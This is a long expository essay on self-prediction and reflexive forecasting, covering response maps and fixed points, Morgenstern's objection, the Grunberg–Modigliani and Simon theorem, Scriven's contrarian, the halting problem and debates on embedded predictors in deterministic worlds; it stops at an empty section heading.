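# Can a predictor of other agents be applied to itself without paradox?

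## What is different about predicting oneself, and the first fixed-point answer (1928–1954)

Self-prediction is forecasting one's own future outputs or actions. A person does it when she tells a friend whether she will come to dinner, and a central bank does it when it publishes the interest rate it expects to set. A computer program does it when it applies a model of how programs behave to itself. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for about a century over whether this is an ordinary case of prediction. Some hold that an agent is an object like any other, so a good enough predictor of agents can predict itself too. Others hold that a forecast of oneself can change the outcome, and that sometimes no forecast will then be right. The dispute began among economists, who had met a similar difficulty in forecasting markets, and the first mathematical answer dates from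 1954.

Suppose a model has watched many agents, each of which picks 0 or 1. For each agent, it gives a probability that the agent will pick 1. Its forecasts are good. For example, about 70 per cent of the agents to which it gives 0.7 pick 1. The model is a *predictor*, which here means any system, human or machine, that forecasts behaviour or gives probabilities for it. So far it has done only *third-party prediction*, in which the agents are neither the predictor itself nor affected by the forecast. Now someone gives the model its own choice between 0 and 1, and asks it for the probability that it will pick 1.

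The answer depends on how the pick is connected to the forecast. If a separate part of the machine makes the pick and never receives the forecast, the question is like all the earlier ones, and a record of the machine's past picks will help. If the machine picks at random, using the probability it has just stated, any forecast is right. If an engineer has wired the machine to pick 1 whenever the stated probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise, every forecast is wrong, and more data will not help. The machine predicts itself in all three cases, so self-prediction alone does not cause the failure.

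### Three differences from predicting others

One difference is that an agent that forecasts itself has the forecast before it acts, and may act on it. Published forecasts of other people have the same feature. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples from digital services. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. A video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click.

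Self-prediction also makes the predictor part of what it has to represent, and such a predictor is called an *embedded predictor*. For example, a program that forecasts the electricity use of the building it runs in needs some model of its own workload, because computing the forecast draws power even if nobody reads it. If the only way to forecast a program were to run a copy of it step by step, self-prediction would be impossible, because a run of T steps would have to contain a complete copied run of T steps plus at least one step to read the result, and no finite run is long enough for that. A predictor can avoid this only with a shortcut, such as a coarse model of itself or a known regularity in its own behaviour, and how well it predicts itself then depends on how good the shortcut is.

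Finally, a person predicting her own action can also determine it by choosing. Someone wondering whether she will go to a party can look at how often she has gone to parties before, but she can also just decide. A pollster cannot decide an election this way. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sensibly hold any probability for an act while she is still choosing it.

The economists of 1928 to 1954 dealt only with forecasts that become known to the people they are about. Their forecasters stood outside the market or electorate and did not decide the outcome. Their mathematics still applies to self-prediction whenever an agent responds to its own forecast in a definite way, and it is the easiest part of the subject to state exactly.

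### The response map, with five cases

Let f(p) be the true probability of the event when the predictor's forecast is p. The function f is the *response map*, which economists usually call the reaction function. A forecast p is correct once made if f(p) = p, and such a p is a *fixed point*. On a graph of true probability against forecast, the fixed points are where the curve of f meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

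If the agent ignores the forecast, f is constant, say f(p) = 0.7. The only fixed point is 0.7, and the predictor finds it from frequencies, as in ordinary prediction.

The machine that picks at random with its stated probability p has f(p) = p, so every forecast is a fixed point. A predictor can have a perfect record under this map without learning anything about the world, because any forecast it made would be correct.

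The wired-up machine is a strict *contrarian*, an agent or device that does the opposite of what is predicted of it. (Philosophers also call this a "counterpredictive device" or a "frustrator".) Its map is f(p) = 1 for p below one half and f(p) = 0 otherwise. The machine is certain to pick 1 if the forecast is 0.3, and certain to pick 0 if it is 0.5 or 0.8. The map has no fixed point, and even the best forecast, 0.5, is off by one half.

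Many agents become less likely to do something when it is forecast, without always doing the opposite. Suppose an agent forecast to act with probability p acts with frequency f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. Setting f(p) equal to p gives 1.5p = 0.9, so the only fixed point is 0.6. A predictor that does not know the formula can still approach 0.6 by using the frequency it observes after each forecast as its next forecast. If it starts at 0.2, its next forecasts are 0.8, 0.5, 0.65, 0.575 and 0.6125. Each is half as far from 0.6 as the one before, and on the opposite side. A fixed point that repeated correction approaches in this way is called *attracting*.

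The last case is f(p) = p²(3 − 2p). An agent has this map if it draws three times, with probability p of getting a 1 each time, and goes with the majority. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the predictor starts from 0.55 and corrects itself repeatedly, its forecast goes to 0.575, 0.611, 0.664, 0.737, 0.829 and on towards 1. From 0.45 it falls towards 0 in mirror-image steps. The middle fixed point is therefore *repelling*. A forecast of exactly 0.5 is correct, but correction moves every nearby forecast further from it. A fixed point attracts nearby forecasts if the slope of f there is strictly between −1 and 1, and repels them if the slope is steeper. Here the slope is 1.5 at the middle and 0 at both ends.

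### Morgenstern's objection

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") in 1928, when many of his colleagues hoped to predict the economy with the new statistics. According to Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), he wrote the book during a stay at Harvard, whose Economic Service forecast business conditions from a set of "ABC curves". Morgenstern thought the economy too complex for such regular patterns. He also argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", an objection that would apply even to a forecaster with perfect data.

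The argument is that people believe an authoritative forecast and act on it, which changes the outcome and makes the forecast false. A clever forecaster will anticipate this and publish a figure that allows for the reaction, but people react to the corrected figure too, which calls for another correction, and so on without end. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce a valid public forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that he thought this distinguished forecasting social events from forecasting natural ones. The philosopher Roger Buck retold what was already a common example in 1963. In his version, quoted in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026), an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, the growers believe him and use their land for other things, and the glut never comes.

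Morgenstern's illustration was a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes is on the train to Dover, pursued by Professor Moriarty. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at the stop before. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern called this "an insoluble paradox" and thought it became worse with more people, as in any real economy. According to Friedman, he returned to the example in a 1935 article on foresight and economic equilibrium. It appears again in *The Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which he wrote with the mathematician John von Neumann. In game theory, the players can end the regress by randomising. In the simplest version, where only capture counts, each man chooses between the two stations by tossing a fair coin. Moriarty can then correctly forecast that Holmes is equally likely to get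 off at either station, but this doesn't help him decide where to wait.

Morgenstern moves too quickly from Holmes to the wheat growers, whose cases differ. Holmes wants to prove the forecast wrong, whereas the growers only want to make money and respond to a forecast of low prices by planting somewhat less. An endless chain of corrections also proves less than Morgenstern thought. Under f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, a predictor that starts from 0.2 can keep correcting forever without making an exactly correct forecast. Yet a forecast of 0.6 would have needed no correction, because f(0.6) = 0.6.

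### The reply of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, turned this observation into a theorem, and Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to elections that year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody affected by it hears, from a public one. They assumed that a correct private prediction was possible and asked whether publishing it added a new obstacle. They thought the reaction to publication could be known because, as Harel quotes them, private prediction already requires the forecaster to know how people form expectations and act on them. Their theorem requires the predicted quantity to have lower and upper bounds and the response map to be continuous, so that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Under these conditions, at least one forecast will come true when published.

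The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region without holes or dents (an interval, a disc, a solid ball) into itself, then at least one point stays where it was. Grunberg and Modigliani needed the full theorem to cover forecasts of many variables at once, but for a single number, ordinary calculus is enough. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. Then g(0) cannot be negative, because an outcome cannot lie below 0, and g(1) cannot be positive, because an outcome cannot lie above 1. Since g is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe Simon's version as the fact that nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the diagonal, lifting the pencil or leaving the square.

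Simon studied how polls affect votes. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues define the two effects he had in mind. In a bandwagon effect voters move towards the leading party, and in an underdog effect they move towards the trailing one. Suppose candidate A would win 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that A loses one and a half points for each point a published forecast is above 50 per cent, and gains one and a half for each point it is below. These figures are invented and make the underdog effect very strong. If the forecast gives A p per cent, with p between 40 and 60, A's share is then 52 − 1.5(p − 50). Outside that range the effect levels off.

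If a pollster publishes her private forecast of 52 percent for A, A gets 49 and loses. If she publishes 49 instead, A gets 53.5 and wins, and if she publishes 53.5, A gets 46.75. Further corrections miss by more and more until they alternate between 37 and 67. A correct public forecast exists, even though these corrections, like those in Morgenstern's regress, never reach it. If she publishes 50.8, the underdog effect takes 1.2 points from the 52 A would otherwise get, and A wins with exactly 50.8. In the bandwagon version, A gains half a point for each forecast point above 50. Publishing 52 then yields 53, publishing 53 yields 53.5, and the corrections approach the correct forecast of 54.

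The underdog case also shows that the theorem does not rely on successive forecasts converging. A forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense solves the equation f(p) = p before publishing anything, and whether a series of failed forecasts would have led her to the same number is a separate question. Buck (1963) took the theorem to mean that a forecaster who keeps adjusting will eventually catch up with the public, provided the adjusted forecasts converge. Grunberg and Modigliani called this an "admittedly tempting mistake" in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965).

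### Where the reply needs help

Most critics have attacked the assumption of continuity. Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, held that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem was misplaced and that what he had to prove was sociological, not mathematical. Simon replied in the same journal that year and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In 1998 the physicist John Barrow wrote in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices." Harel collects concrete examples. In a town with ten voters and two candidates, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so it cannot vary continuously. Newspapers round their polls, and readers round them further, so voters react in steps. A third example, from Henshel's *The Grunberg/Modigliani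 and Simon possibility theorem* (1995), is that shops charge $39.99 because demand drops suddenly at $40. Henshel suspected that the theorem was logically sound but applied to no actual cases.

These objections are not equally damaging. The ten voters are a problem only for someone who forecasts the exact count. Even in a tiny town, the expected share and the probability that A wins can vary smoothly with the forecast if each voter's probability of choosing A does. Barrow's objection likewise holds for forecasts of choices but not for forecasts of their probabilities. The forum post *Fixed points and free will* illustrates the difference with a program that reads one bit and prints the other, so no bit given to it matches its output. If an agent instead receives a probability and answers with a probability that depends continuously on the one it received, then a correct forecast exists by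 Brouwer's theorem.

However, if the agent's response to the forecast is discontinuous, a correct forecast may not exist, even when forecasts are probabilities. The same post describes an agent that always picks one option when the forecast is close to even, and tosses a fair coin when the forecast is lopsided. If the dividing lines are at 0.25 and 0.75, for example, f(p) is 1 between them and 0.5 elsewhere, so no forecast is correct.

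Rounding can rule out an exactly correct forecast, but the resulting error is small. If the voters in the underdog example respond only to whole percentages, a published 50 produces 52 and a published 51 produces 50.5, so no whole number is exactly right. But 51 misses by only half a point, and few people would call that a failed forecast. In general, if a response map is continuous apart from jumps no larger than d, some forecast misses by no more than about d/2. The strict contrarian is the extreme case, with a jump of 1 and a least miss of one half. A jump can eliminate every correct forecast only if it goes downward across the diagonal, the line where outcome equals forecast. If all the voters in a town swing to A when the forecast is above 50 per cent and desert A when it is below, the map is as discontinuous as the contrarian's, but 0 and 100 per cent are both correct forecasts. Continuity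 is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a correct forecast to exist. Harel grants this, and says that where continuity fails, one has to examine the particular case. Henshel's $40 threshold violates a condition of the theorem, but that doesn't prove that no correct price forecast exists.

Knowing the response map is the more serious requirement. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the map depends on how far people believe the forecast, so a forecaster has to know that too, and may never find a correct forecast even though one exists. In the underdog example, suppose the voters respond half as strongly as the pollster thinks. The published 50.8 then produces 51.4, and the correct forecast would have been about 51.1. The error here is small, but the theorem doesn't limit its size. Harel adds a case in which there may be no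 map to know. A physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days, and in response an engineer invents a way to stop it. If nobody could have foreseen the invention, nobody could have written down f. Harel admits that inventions upset private forecasts too, so the problem isn't unique to published ones, although a published forecast may provoke inventions that would otherwise not have happened.

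Palacio-Vera's own model requires less of the forecaster. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing between two roads, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors who have heard a rumour about their bank. After each round, everyone revises their expectation by a fraction α of the last error. A simple group of hermits has f(p) = 1 − p. If they start by expecting 0.2 and correct the whole error (α = 1), their expectations alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever. If they correct 80 per cent of it, their expectations go 0.2, 0.68, 0.392, 0.565 and settle at 0.5. A forecaster who announced 0.5 would eventually be right even if people only half believed her, though she might be wrong for several rounds first. With trackers, any forecast that everyone fully believes comes true.

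Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a theorem, proved by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, that guarantees exactly one stable answer and gives a procedure for reaching it. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon provided neither. The theorem applies to machine-learning models that are repeatedly retrained on data the previous version has influenced. It requires a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) that curves enough as the model changes, and data that shift only moderately in response to the model. For a single probability and squared error, this means that the slopes of the response map must always be smaller in size than some fixed number below 1. The map 0.9 − 0.5p meets this requirement, but the strong underdog effect and majority voting over three draws do not.

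Without such a condition there may be several correct forecasts. Economists later treated this as a subject of its own. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces a line from the 1954 proofs to John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations agree with the predictions of the economic model that describes them. In the 1980s this line of work led to "sunspot" equilibria, where an economy has several self-consistent outcomes and an irrelevant signal that everyone watches can determine which one occurs. Modigliani and Simon were themselves critical of rational expectations.

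Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, returned to the question of whether a correct forecast exists, using a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. He required the forecast to be statistically correct, which means roughly that its stated probabilities match what happens when traders believe them. He found that unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data, a correct one may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies. A small market, a standard example in the economics of information rather than Jordan's own model, shows how this can happen. The coming harvest will be good or bad. Insiders know which, and outsiders rely on a public forecast computed from today's price. If the outsiders learn nothing from the forecast, the price differs between the two cases, so a forecast computed from it reveals the harvest. Suppose that if the outsiders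 do learn the truth, their trading exactly offsets the insiders' trading. The price is then the same in both cases, so a forecast computed from it reveals nothing. Either way, the result contradicts the assumption about what the outsiders learn. The example depends on an exact cancellation, so it shows that this failure is possible but gives little indication of how often it occurs in real markets.

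Grunberg and Modigliani conceded one exception. Where people set out to falsify the forecast, they wrote, the situation is a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first, and "correct public prediction is here impossible". They did not think the case empirically important. Harel disagrees, and suggests that growers under a price cap might deliberately produce less than a ministry economist forecasts, at a short-term loss, to discredit the controlled price. The motive is plausible, but there is no documented instance, and Harel acknowledges that firms would hide such a scheme. How often people do this hardly matters for self-prediction, because a program with no motive at all can falsify a forecast if one line of its code reverses it.

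### Four things that people call a paradox

Writers who find self-prediction paradoxical have had at least four problems in mind. The simplest is that sometimes no consistent forecast exists, as with the strict contrarian. A second is that sometimes several consistent forecasts exist, as with the agent that follows the majority of three draws. Even a predictor that knows this agent perfectly cannot deduce which forecast to give, because 0, 1/2 and 1 would all be correct.

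A forecast can also come true only because someone made it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the 1940s. In his definition, quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), a false view of a situation evokes new behaviour that makes the view come true. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing can ruin the bank. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an AI version in which a model forecasts a fall in the stock market, people who rely on the model sell, and the market falls. These cases involve no contradiction, but they lack the usual link between accuracy and evidence, since the opposite forecast might have been just as accurate.

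The remaining problem, which comes from the theory of computation, is that a correct answer exists but no method computes it. A *Turing machine*, described by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936, is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. It can compute whatever an ordinary program can. The *halting problem* is to write one program that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. No such program exists. If H were one, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes a program's code and runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. D then loops for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops". When D is run on its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about that run.

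This is a *diagonal argument*, which proves that no method covers every case. It takes any proposed method and builds a case that uses the method's answer to do the opposite. The name comes from a table with one row for each program and one column for each program's code as an input. D differs from every row on the diagonal, where a program's row meets the column for its own code, so D cannot be any of the rows.

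The same construction works on the model that forecasts picks of 0 and 1. Suppose the model is a program M that reads an agent's code and prints the pick it expects. We can then build an agent C that runs M on C's own code and picks the other number. (Programs can obtain their own code by a standard trick.) If M never prints anything, C never picks. So no program forecasts every agent correctly, however much it has learned. A second program can forecast C by running M and reversing its answer, provided M gives one, but the same construction produces an agent that this second program can't forecast correctly. C is a separate agent that consults M, and M has the same problem in predicting itself only if it makes its own pick by reversing its forecast of that pick.

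## Can a predictor inside a deterministic world foresee its own behaviour? (1950–2025)

The agent C, which runs the model M on its own code and picks the other number, is an ordinary program that somebody could build, so it raises a question about physics as well as computation. A world is deterministic if its complete state at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in such a world and could calculate the world's whole future. A machine inside the world with the same knowledge should be able to calculate what C will pick and what the machine itself will do next. Since 1950 a series of philosophers have argued that no such machine is possible, but they disagree about why.

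### Popper's calculator

Karl Popper gave the first version of the argument in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950). He argued against "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that science could in principle predict any event, to any precision, from within the world. *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, by Takács, quotes Popper as granting the predictor all the laws of physics and the ability to do all the relevant mathematics.

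The trouble comes from two further premises, that the predictor is a physical machine and that it is part of the system it has to predict. A physical machine disturbs its surroundings when it gathers information about them, because nothing in nature works as what Popper called a "one-way membrane". The surroundings then depend partly on the predictor, so to forecast them completely it must also forecast itself, which requires a complete description of its own present state. But recording the description changes the state, and recording the change changes it again, so the description is never complete. Popper concluded that a calculating machine cannot predict all its own future states, and that even the world of classical physics is therefore indeterministic.

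The step about self-description is weaker than it looks. A program can obtain its own code, and if its memory is blank when it starts, the code completely describes its starting state, so it could simulate itself from there. It still couldn't predict its behaviour in advance, because the simulation would take too long.

Popper also argued from logic. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer whether it will be able to determine tomorrow if the information it then holds is consistent. It will not be able to, and Popper argued that it cannot answer the question today either. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that a computer need not be built to attempt such questions. One that prints an error message whenever it receives them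 will behave quite predictably.

### MacKay's informed chooser

Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, applied the problem to people in a 1960 article and in his 1967 lecture *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe*. Suppose that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and that scientists can observe a woman's brain without disturbing it and calculate that she will choose to drink tea. Their calculation started from a brain that had not heard the forecast. On the mechanical view, taking in information is a physical event, so telling her the forecast changes her brain, and the calculation no longer describes it. She is therefore not mistaken if she doesn't regard her choice as settled, even though the scientists can be sure of it if they don't tell her.

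The scientists could try to allow for the effect of telling her their forecast. With two drinks, she can respond in only four ways. She may take tea whatever they say, take coffee whatever they say, take the drink they name, or take the other one. In each of the first three cases, at least one forecast would come true if announced. Every announcement fails only in the last case, where she is a contrarian. So MacKay's argument shows that a forecast worked out for someone who hasn't heard it may not hold once they have, but it doesn't show that people falsify what they hear about themselves.

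### Scriven's contrarian

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, studied the case where the prediction is not announced to the contrarian. His predictor reasons from a body of information about a chooser, who must take one of two or more options. The chooser is rational and physically able to take any of them. Surprising the predictor is worth more to him than the difference between his best option and his worst. He has the same information as the predictor, and enough computing power to draw every conclusion from it about his choice before he has to make it.

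For example, suppose one option is worth 10 to him, the other is worth 7, and a surprise is worth 4. If the predictor expects him to take the 10, he does better by taking the 7, for a total of 11. If a surprise is worth only 2, he takes the 10 even when the predictor expects it, and the argument doesn't apply.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the information implies that he will take a certain option, and he does take it. He has the information, so he reaches the same conclusion and knows that the predictor has reached it. He then takes a different option, which contradicts the supposition. So the information implies either no forecast of his choice or a false one. The economists' forecasters could always keep a dangerous forecast private, but secrecy doesn't help Scriven's predictor, because the chooser works out the forecast himself.

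A contrarian could also toss a coin, and the predictor would then be right half the time. Duplicating the forecast is better, because the predictor is then never right. If a surprise is worth 4, duplicating the forecast gains 2 over a random choice when there are two options, but only 0.4 when there are ten, because a random choice among ten already differs from the forecast nine times out of ten.

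Scriven thought that the chooser could falsify forecasts of frequencies too. If the predictor concludes that the chooser will pick from the first half of the list r per cent of the time, the chooser can do so 100 − r per cent of the time. But this rule fails at r = 50, where the forecast and the outcome agree. To falsify every forecast of a frequency, the chooser needs a rule whose output jumps at some value of r, as the wired-up machine's does.

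Another objection is that if we knew everything about a man, he could not do the opposite of what we predicted. In reply, Scriven proposes an experiment on himself. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, he has falsified every guess, and the chance that none of them matched the psychologist's prediction is one in 1,024.

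Scriven concluded that determinism does not make everything predictable. He thought an exact explanation of the choice was still possible in principle after the event, but he left open whether anyone could find one in practice. The argument also applies to computers, since a programmer can give one the same motive.

### Who finishes first?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's proof assumes, without argument, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing time at once. The predictor's failure is significant only if it had enough time, because otherwise a better predictor might have succeeded. The chooser also needs enough time to duplicate the forecast. But the amount of time each needs depends on how much the other needs.

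Suppose the predictor and the chooser can each learn the other's result only by tracing the other's run step by step, and then need one more step to use it. If the chooser runs for a steps and the predictor for p steps, then for both to finish, p must be at least a + 1 and a must be at least p + 1. That would make p at least p + 2, which is impossible. The table shows what happens if a predictor that runs out of steps guesses 0, and a chooser that runs out picks 0.

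| Predictor's limit | Chooser's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 900 steps | The chooser runs out and picks 0. The predictor sees this and correctly forecasts 0 at step 901. |
| 1,000 steps | 1,100 steps | The predictor runs out and guesses 0. The chooser sees this and picks 1 at step 1,001. |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | Both run out. The guess of 0 happens to be right. |

Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some possible chooser that defeats it. They deny that any single chooser defeats every possible predictor, which Scriven needed to call a choice unpredictable in principle. Letting the chooser wait for as long as the duplication takes would not help him, because a predictor may then have unlimited time too, and when two such machines meet, neither ever stops. *Free Will and Speed of Computation* (1971), by the statistician I. J. Good, also makes the outcome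 depend on which side calculates faster.

This is a good reply to Scriven, but it doesn't work against a simpler contrarian. If the predictor has to give its forecast by pressing a button at 11.59, and a device reads the button and does the opposite at noon, the device doesn't need to duplicate anything and extra speed doesn't help the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers prefer this version for that reason, as does the philosopher Jenann Ismael. But it requires the predictor to reveal its forecast, which Scriven had wanted to avoid.

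### Why a machine cannot run ahead of itself

A machine that predicts itself by simulating its own run step by step falls steadily further behind. If it takes ten steps to simulate one, then after 1,000 steps the simulation has reached step 100, and the simulated machine has simulated only ten steps of its own. Memory is also a limit. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory needs all of them to store an arbitrary state of that memory, which leaves no room for the simulating program unless the state has a pattern that allows a shorter description.

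The diagonal argument shows why a cleverer method than tracing won't help in general. Suppose a program could tell, in under 500 steps, what any program of a certain size will have picked by step 1,000. It would have to cover a version of C, which would reverse the predicted answer before step 1,000, so the prediction would be wrong. Svozil (2007) uses similar reasoning, from problems that no program can solve, to derive limits on prediction in physics.

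A machine can still forecast itself in many particular cases. For example, a program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and then pick 1 if the total is even. The addition takes a million steps, but the total is half of 1,000,000 × 1,000,001, or 500,000,500,000. A part of the program that uses this formula can forecast almost at once that the program will pick 1.

Forecasts also become more reliable as they become less specific. A computer that cannot forecast every state of its memory tomorrow may still forecast correctly that it will run its backup at midnight. Scriven himself notes that a predictor can be sure the contrarian will take one of his options and, if there are a hundred, nearly sure that he will not take the last one.

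A predictor can also avoid the paradox by hiding its forecast from the target, if the target can't reconstruct it. Scriven argued that God could foresee our choices only by hiding the knowledge from us or by taking away our capacity to want to falsify it. A machine can do something similar if one part stores a forecast that the part making the choice never reads or computes.

The physicist Seth Lloyd uses the computational limits to explain why people think they are free. As Ismael (2019) summarises his argument in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, no general method can tell you whether you will reach a decision at all, and finding out what you will decide takes something at least as complex as deciding. Ismael finds this explanation peculiar, because someone who got the result by a faster method could still do the opposite. But the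 difficulty of computing a decision and the ability to defy a forecast are separate obstacles. A chess program searching for the best move isn't designed to falsify forecasts, yet it may have no quicker way to find its move than to finish the search. A contrarian choosing between two buttons is simple to compute and still falsifies every forecast it receives.

### Inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers revived the debate by distinguishing embedded predictors from external ones. An embedded predictor's forecast is a physical event in the world. An external predictor observes from outside, as Laplace's intellect seems to, and nothing in the world can react to its forecast. They give the embedded predictor unlimited precision and computing power, then pair it with a device that reads its forecast, 0 or 1, and outputs the other number.

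They explain this by counting equations and unknowns. The initial state of the world fixes both the number P that the predictor prints and the number A that the device picks. The external observer's forecast is a third unknown, and a third equation sets it equal to A, so a correct forecast always exists. For the embedded predictor, the third equation is P = A, which adds a requirement but no new unknown. P and A are already fixed, so they may or may not be equal. A contrarian device picks A = 1 − P, which can't equal P if both must be 0 or 1. Suppose the predictor prints 0 when it finds no consistent answer. Anyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the device will pick 1. But if the predictor printed 1 instead, the device would pick 0.

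Full information therefore does imply a true forecast, contrary to what Scriven said, but the predictor can't state it without making it false. Rummens adds, in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), that the predictor may even hold the correct forecast in memory, so long as it doesn't reveal it.

Rummens and Cuypers go too far when they suggest that a forecast that affects its target will generally have no consistent value. MacKay's woman has four possible ways of responding to an announcement of her choice, and three of them allow a correct announcement. With ten options there are ten billion ways of responding, and about 65 per cent of them allow at least one correct announcement. This count doesn't show how often each occurs in nature, but it gives no reason to regard the consistent ones as exceptional. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described a consistent case in 1968, in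 which a man reads a complete book of his own life and then does everything in it. Rummens and Cuypers admit that some deterministic world might contain such a book, though they call it a quirk.

### Three diagnoses compared

Ismael imagines a perfect predictor that must tell a device which of its two lights, red or green, it will switch on, when the device is built to switch on the other one. Deterministic laws plainly allow such a device, so she infers that they don't allow the predictor. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events determines what comes next only together with the fact that the list is complete, and a predictor inside the world can't establish that fact by collecting more events. The problem is sharper in relativity because nothing travels faster than light, so an event depends only on things from which light could have reached it. A lamp that comes on at 12.01 can depend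 on a signal that was still 18 million kilometres away at noon, when no predictor beside the lamp could have detected it.

This shows that embedded predictors lack complete knowledge, but that doesn't seem to be why they fail with the lamp. Engineers predict how lamps will behave without surveying 18 million kilometres of space. Dorst's stronger objection, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, is that a predictor might guess the missing facts, and nothing Ismael says about knowledge explains why the guess has to be wrong.

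Dorst prefers Ismael's 2016 answer, which treats the laws of nature as summaries of everything that ever happens. On this view, the laws depend on every event, including the forecast and its failure, so a predictor that gets this forecast wrong cannot have had the right laws. Dorst concedes that the answer requires a view of time on which the future does not yet exist, and that this may conflict with relativity.

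The second half of Ismael's paper gives an answer that assumes less: the past affects the lamp only through the forecast. A correct guess about the whole state of the world has to include the predictor, and therefore the word it is about to say. If the word is "red", the lamp will be green, and a predictor that calculated correctly from its guess and reported the result would have said "green". So no state of the world contains that predictor, that guess and a working device. Dorst would say that this only restates the impossibility. But Garrett and Joaquin (2021) argue that the impossibility needs no further explanation, and Dorst himself compares it with Turing's halting theorem, for which nobody demanded one.

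Victor Gijsbers holds in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2021) that the whole difficulty comes from the halting problem. According to Takács, he thinks that neither the announcement nor the predictor's place in the world matters. If the target can run the predictor's method, it can compute the forecast and do the opposite. A disembodied observer using the same method would also fail. Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example works but denies that every case works this way. The device that reverses a button press raises no undecidable question, since a table with two rows describes its whole behaviour. Rummens also concedes that it is unclear what powers an external predictor has, and that philosophers should probably drop the idea of one.

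The explanation that covers the most cases is that the target's act depends on the forecast in such a way that no forecast would come true (the response map has no fixed point). The target may receive the forecast, as the lamp does, or compute it from shared information, as Scriven's chooser does. Rummens and Cuypers allow for both. Gijsbers's observer outside the world also fits if "the forecast" means the output of a method rather than a particular printed number. The halting problem accounts only for targets that can run the predictor's method, and Ismael's argument from relativity concerns missing information that a lucky guess could supply.

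### Is self-prediction impossible outright?

Takács defends the much stronger conclusion that no physical agent can ever predict its own decisions. In the central example, Peter's computer calculates from his brain state that he will make a certain choice, and he reads the result on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain. Takács says that the changed state leads to a different choice, so the forecast was wrong, and that a corrected forecast would change his brain again.

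But a different brain state does not have to produce a different choice. Reading that he will order paella changes Peter's brain, but he may still order it because he likes it. Takács correctly writes that the forecast "can" become obsolete, but the conclusion that Peter can never predict his decision doesn't follow. The argument works better against the claim that Peter could predict his exact brain state, where the limits on time and memory do apply.

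The appeal to computation has a similar gap. Takács takes Gijsbers to have shown that nobody can ever predict any deterministic system, but in the passage Takács quotes, Gijsbers says only that the predictor will fail "in general". Turing's theorem shows that no program can answer correctly for every program, but a program can still answer correctly for a great many, and the one with the addition formula answers correctly for itself. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, also denies that the paradox implies a fundamentally unpredictable universe.

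Popper's successors have established that no embedded predictor can correctly predict every possible target that has access to its forecasts and time to use them. But whether a given predictor must fail at predicting itself depends on how its forecast affects what it does. In Ismael's example, a machine asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no" will be wrong whether it displays "yes" or "no", but the same machine will be right either way if asked whether the answer is "yes".

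## Probabilities for one's own pending choice (1977–2026)

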